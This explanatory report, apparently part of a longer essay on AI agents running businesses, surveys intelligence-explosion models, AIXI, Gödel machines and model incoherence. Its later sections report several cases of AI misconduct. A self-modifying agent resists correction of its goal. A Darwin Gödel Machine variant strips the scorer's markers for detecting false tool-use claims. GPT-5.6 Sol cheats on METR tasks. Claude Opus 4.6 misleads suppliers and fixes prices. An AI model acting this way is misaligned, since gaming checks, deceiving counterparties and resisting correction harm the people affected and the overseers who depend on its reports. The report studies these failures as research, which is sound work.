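Two models gave contradictory answers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), so values above 1 mean that labour can replace computing power without limit. In the first model, σ was 2.58. The second model measured computing power by the number of experiments a firm could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and σ came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, extra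 researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments in the second model never varies, although the model is meant to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that the second model's estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which suggests that the assumed proportion was far too low.

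Fixed hardware could also limit progress if new algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. An AI that found the better algorithms would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

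### Whether AI progress could feed on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how AI might improve faster and faster without new hardware. Suppose the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. Progress accelerates if the next doubling needs fewer than four papers, because the two researchers can write them in less than the two months the first doubling took.

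| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for the first three doublings |
|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last: 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Twice as many as the last: 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| One and a half times as many: 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last case, the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, although physical limits would stop any real system long before that. Progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency. For computer vision, Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4.

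That estimate includes researchers but not the growth in their computing power. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), allowing for computing bottlenecks cuts the return to research about threefold, to below 1. Even so, the first doubling of efficiency after full automation could come quickly. If it took a month and the return was 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency would still grow about 30-fold in the first year.

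Training new models is another delay, since it can take months. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms would also shorten training, and that improvements to scaffolding need no new model. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could, within a year and without more hardware, improve its software by the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to make progress self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. By their estimate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).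 They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

The survey behind this figure probably overstates the gain. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, would imply only 2% to 4% a point. Better tools also raise total research output by less than they raise staff productivity, because research depends on computing power too. But spreading the gain evenly may hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the average since early 2025 than about late 2026.

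The easiest improvements may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but then contributes little until someone builds a taller one. However, The Decoder reports that contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent that can test bad ideas with little effort may eventually find some of the harder improvements.

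Income provides another feedback loop, which lets AI gain hardware without designing any. Better AI earns more, and its developer can spend the money on chips made by people in existing factories. An agent running a profitable business could do the same on a small scale by renting more computing power. This loop is slower than rewriting code because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

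Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not help an agent run a shop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code faster, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities could improve quickly because computers can test them, while skills that depend on customers or scarce data lag behind. Forethought replies that an AI could use its narrow abilities to design an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that this algorithm would very likely work on practical tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues agree this is possible and suggest that the algorithm might update a model's weights while the model is in use. If the algorithm ran on existing chips, a shopkeeping agent could learn from each bad month without new hardware.

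## Comparison with idealised superintelligent agents

Bostrom described what a superintelligence might do, and other researchers have tried to define the best possible agent mathematically. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) set out the best-known definition, AIXI, a reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward, aiming for the highest total reward. It assumes only that some computer program could produce its surroundings.

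If real agents become more like AIXI as they improve, its abilities show the direction in which they are developing, and they may share some of its faults. If they don't, arguments that assume a perfect agent, as many arguments about the paperclip maximiser do, are of little use for understanding the agents that companies build.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards, like simulations of possible worlds. AIXI considers every possible program and keeps those that reproduce everything it has observed so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more confidence. Ray Solomonoff introduced the method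 in 1964 to predict sequences, and Hutter extended it to choosing actions.

Let V(p, q) be the total reward that plan p would earn, up to some horizon, in the world that program q simulates. AIXI takes the action a that maximises

max over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q),

where the sum covers every program q that fits the observations, and p ranges over the plans that begin with a. In other words, AIXI averages each plan's reward over all the worlds it might be in, takes the first step of the best plan, and recalculates after the next observation.

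For example, suppose a shop earns $10 a day and only two programs fit its records. In the first, which is 10 bits long, customers would accept a higher price and the shop would earn $12 a day. In the second, which is 12 bits long, nobody would buy at the higher price. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so the programs have probabilities of 80% and 20%.

| Situation | Keep the old price | Try the higher price, and go back if it fails |
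|---|---|---|
| One day left | $10 | 0.8 × $12 + 0.2 × $0 = $9.60 |
| Ten days left, and lost customers return | $100 | 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $90 = $114 |
| Ten days left, and lost customers never return | $100 | 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $0 = $96 |

AIXI keeps the old price if only one day is left, but with ten days left it tries the higher price, because it can use what it learns on the first day during the other nine. Nobody has to program it to experiment. But if lost customers would never return, AIXI doesn't take the risk, so it never finds out that they would probably have paid more.

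### How fast the ideal learns

AIXI also learns from past data. Its initial weights contain no facts about customers or prices, so it has to learn them from its own observations. It can still find strategies that nobody has tried, because it works out the results of each possible action under every explanation that fits its observations. Learning from past data therefore doesn't in itself rule out new strategies. People who hold the first view need a further argument about imitation, or about what a finite network can learn.

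Solomonoff proved a limit on how many mistakes such a predictor makes. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a sequence of bits, and let aₜ be the probability that the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes at step t. The squared error at that step is (1 − aₜ)². Hutter's proof for a sequence with no randomness has three steps:

1. The product of all the aₜ is the probability of the whole sequence. This is at least 2^(−K), because the shortest program alone has that much weight.
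2. For any probability a, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a.
3. Adding up the errors therefore gives at most −½ ln 2^(−K), which equals (ln 2 / 2) × K.

If K is 1,000, the total squared error cannot exceed about 347, however long the sequence is. For sequences with some randomness, the same limit applies to the expected error, apart from an additive constant.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains the result in terms of wrong guesses. Whenever the predictor's favoured bit is wrong, candidate programs with at least half of the remaining weight are eliminated. The correct program has a weight of at least 2^(−1,000), so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

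A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, and a program that described a real shop and its customers would be far longer. Prior knowledge reduces what remains to be learned. If it took 100,000 bits to describe retailing in general and another 1,000 to describe what is specific to one shop, a predictor that already knew the general part could make roughly a hundredth as many mistakes as one that started from nothing. A pretrained model has this kind of advantage over AIXI, although its learning comes with no such guarantee.

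Hutter notes that no similar bound can hold for an agent that acts. Suppose a shop must sign an exclusive ten-year contract with one of two suppliers, and one of them will soon stop delivering. A predictor that picks the wrong supplier has made one error out of its thousand, but a shop that signs with that supplier goes without deliveries for most of the ten years.

### Why nobody can build AIXI

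To identify which programs fit its observations, AIXI would have to determine whether a program that has been running for a long time will ever produce the next observation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer questions of this kind. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

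Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per action, so choosing an action takes time of order t × 2^l. If l is 100, which is less than 13 characters of text, there are about 10^30 programs. A computer that could finish a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

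Hutter describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent limited to time t and length l. But AIXItl uses about 2^l times as much computation as those agents, so the comparison does not show that it is the best use of a given computer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Tom Sterkenburg's more general result that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's method can have any of the method's optimality properties.

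*AIXI and universal intelligence* (Grigoryan, 2026) describes a 2011 program that approximated the idealised agent AIXI by replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models and searching only some of the possible futures. It did well at simple puzzles and versions of Pac-Man but has not scaled to large problems.

### How a bad starting belief can ruin it

The weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction. If switching languages makes every program at most seven bits longer, the limit on the predictor's wrong guesses rises by only seven. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the same seven bits can cause an agent that acts to fail throughout its lifetime.

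For any policy that a computer can follow, however poor, it is possible to design a programming language that makes AIXI give a large weight to one particular world. In this world, everything is normal while the agent follows the policy, but a single deviation reduces its reward to zero forever. If the language makes ordinary programs seven bits longer, AIXI can begin about 99% certain that it lives in this world. It then follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Experience never corrects the belief, because this world looks normal until the agent deviates. For example, if the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, the belief could keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

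Leike and Hutter also undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim is that no other agent does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. They prove that this is true of every policy, because for any policy, some possible world rewards exactly its choices. Another claim is that AIXI has the highest average reward across all computable worlds when simpler worlds are given more weight. But the weights again depend on the language, and in some languages an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as possible. Leike and Hutter also cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI's shortfall per step does not approach zero in some computable worlds, although Grigoryan says that it does in all of them.

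Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural but report that nobody has defined a natural one. An agent that explored more would eventually correct a false belief, but only by taking actions it expected to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Real agents get their starting beliefs from training on human records, which helps with this problem. Many shopkeepers have raised a price and stayed in business, so a model trained on their accounts has little reason to expect a price rise to ruin the business. However, human records may contain false beliefs of the same kind. If everyone in a trade thought a practice was ruinous and nobody tried it, a model could learn both the belief and the reluctance to test it.

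### An agent outside its own world

Hutter represents the agent, AIXI, and its environment as two computers that exchange messages but can't access each other's memory. Nothing in the environment can damage AIXI's memory or interrupt its reasoning, and the reasoning uses no resources. AIXI also cannot represent itself exactly, because all its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. It could not properly consider what would happen if someone unplugged it, or if a competitor ran another copy of it. Researchers use the term "embeddedness" for the problem of reasoning as a part of the world.

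A real agent faces this problem from the start. Luna's AI costs were about as high as the shop's sales, so an agent in its position should think less about small decisions. An owner who loses enough money can also switch the agent off. Language models have an advantage over AIXI here because their training data describes AI agents, data centres and electricity bills. An agent can therefore reason about its own situation in ordinary terms, as an employee might, without a complete mathematical model of itself, although this reasoning is not guaranteed to be right.

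### Self-modification in theory

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an agent that can rewrite its own code, which is one part of embeddedness. It contains axioms about its hardware, surroundings and goal, and uses them to search for a proof that a rewrite would increase its expected reward. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after finding such a proof.

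The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. To prove that a new way of negotiating would raise a shop's profit, the machine would need axioms about how suppliers respond, and wrong axioms could lead it to prove that a harmful change was beneficial. Some beneficial changes also cannot be proved beneficial, because no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the programming agent that rewrote its own scaffolding, avoided both problems by testing changes instead of proving them beneficial.

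A self-modifying agent also needs a way to judge its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three types of agent that do this differently. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its present goal but overlooks how modifying itself would affect its later behaviour. A realistic agent judges by its present goal and takes this effect into account.

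Suppose an agent running a shop can replace its profit goal with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Each step counts 10% less than the one before. If the agent keeps its goal, it scores 0.6 a step, for a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it changes its goal, it will neglect the shop and score only 0.1 a step by the original goal. The table shows the value each agent calculates.

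| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, while the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and so might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only harmless changes to itself. Such an agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it, which a real agent might have to learn by accident.

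The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the information it receives. Something like this happened when the Darwin Gödel Machine was used in a side experiment to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

Current agents do not fit neatly into any of these types, because developers do not write an explicit formula for how a language model should value its future. The theorem is more useful for designing an agent than for predicting what an existing one will do.

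### Training networks towards the ideal

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to predict as Solomonoff's method would. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. With no limit on the programs or their running times, a network that learned the data perfectly would match the predictions of Solomonoff's method. The network's weights are fixed after training, but it adapts its predictions to each new sequence as it reads, much as a language model learns from its context window.

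Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks. For one simpler family of sequences, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions, and the largest networks matched them. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the output of arbitrary programs, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment exactly how far the networks fell short.

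In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), the networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. Transformers were often the best of them up to that length and the worst beyond it. Their poor performance on longer sequences may have come from how they encoded each symbol's position, since training included no positions above 256. If so, the failure is better evidence about that design choice than about neural networks in general.

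The example of refunds in foreign currency showed that average error can be low even when the error in rare cases is high. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how high it can be for a network that approximates the ideal. If the network's average loss, which training reduces, exceeds the ideal by η, its extra error in a single environment can reach about η × 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each additional bit can therefore double the extra error. However, the weighted average of the extra error across environments is only of order η.

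This worst case resembles KataGo's blind spot, which had almost no effect on ordinary games. The theorem shows how large such errors can be, but not how often trained networks make them. As with the refunds, the possible error grows as an environment becomes more common in use relative to training, so Li and Teng see a case for adding training examples of rare but important tasks.

### Why broadly successful agents need a world model

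AIXI's weighted programs are an explicit model of the world. Language models are not built with one, and LeCun considers their lack of internal world models a fundamental weakness. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

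The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Before 100 visitors see a new display, researchers could ask the agent to commit to one of two goals, either at most k buyers or more than k. A competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. If it chooses "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 22, it is acting as though about 21% of visitors will buy. Enough such choices reveal its estimate of how likely each action is to have each result. These estimates must become more accurate as the agent succeeds more often and at longer goals. An agent that optimises only for the next step need not have such a model.

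This fits the study by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network predicted the next positions of planets without representing the forces on them. It also means no agent can pursue many long goals well by habit alone. The theorem shows that language models must have learned a good enough world model if they succeed this broadly, but it does not show whether they can learn one.

The proof also assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, that the rules are fixed, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Running a shop doesn't meet these assumptions, because rivals hide their plans, customers change their minds, and the shop may not recover from bankruptcy. The result therefore applies more directly to games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 than to business.

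### Whether errors come from a wrong goal or from incoherence

An idealised agent with the wrong goal makes consistent mistakes, since everything it does serves that goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, tested whether real models fail this way. They gave models the same task repeatedly and split the average squared error into bias, which comes from being wrong in the same way every time, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error.

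Suppose a shop needs 10 crates of milk. One agent always orders 14, and another orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0%, and the second's is all variance, so its incoherence is 100%.

Hägele and colleagues tested leading models on programming tasks and on questions about science and safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably. The paper concludes that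 future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while the model becomes more reliable. If a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has less of both, but its incoherence is 67%. The measure also doesn't separate wrong goals from wrong beliefs. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has bias, but probably only because it has learned something false. Conversely, an agent might pursue a wrong goal by a different route each time, which would appear as variance in a measure based on its individual actions.

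Some of the failures of 2026 were also more consistent than the paper's conclusion suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 misled suppliers and fixed prices when instructed to maximise its balance. Both models were competently pursuing a score. Current agents evidently fail in this way as well as through incoherence, and the study gives good evidence only that incoherence remains a large part of the errors on long, difficult tasks.

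### Whether real systems are approaching the ideal

Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, calls AIXI a yardstick for practical systems. Everitt and colleagues similarly treat perfect rationality as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. One reason to expect agents to approach this limit is that departures from it reduce their reward, so developers who notice the departures have an incentive to train them away. Both bias and variance also fell as Hägele's small networks grew, which is consistent with this view.

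Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI needs observations, depends on its starting beliefs and can make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough to avoid it. Weaker agents face the same problems, and no amount of computing would solve them. But AIXI's definition cannot be used to predict how quickly real systems will improve, which abilities they will gain first or what those abilities will cost.

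In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects the picture of a superintelligence as a single rational agent, which he thinks researchers took from an idealised model of human decision makers. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services that each perform certain tasks. One service would develop new services, so AI could improve very quickly without any agent rewriting itself. He argues that high intelligence does not imply broad goals. A translation system, for example, could be superhuman without having any goal beyond the next translation. He also argues that a system made of rational agents need not be a rational agent itself. A buying agent and a selling agent may each maximise their own profit, but the pair does not maximise any single quantity.

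Drexler's account of self-improvement has held up well so far. AI companies improve their models with many agents, tools and human supervisors, and no model retrains itself in pursuit of its own goal. His emphasis on specialised components fits less well, because companies now use the same general model for translation, programming and running a shop. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Andon Labs did so as an experiment, but its losses are unlikely to persuade many shop owners to do the same. If agents become better managers than people, owners will have a stronger reason to hand over such decisions.

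In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to a single scale of intelligence with AIXI or a superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, and they see no principled way to weight the very many goals and environments. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.3 at haggling, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. The first is ahead by 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights, but the second is ahead by 0.57 to 0.50 if haggling counts double. Leike and Hutter reached a similar conclusion within the theory of AIXI when they showed that the choice of programming language can put almost any policy near the top.

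This objection does not apply to an agent that is better than people at everything, since it would be ahead under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an agent is unlikely. Because AI works so differently from a brain, they expect it to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. But a different design does not guarantee that people will keep an advantage. A calculator, for example, works nothing like a brain and is better than people at every kind of arithmetic.

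Current agents have uneven abilities. In 2026, agents proved new theorems but also ordered eggs for a café without a stove. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing broad conclusions from either kind of result, since people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions. However, AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise them in one number. This is some evidence for a general ability, but only across the kinds of task that benchmarks measure, few of which involve months of dealing with customers, suppliers and rivals.
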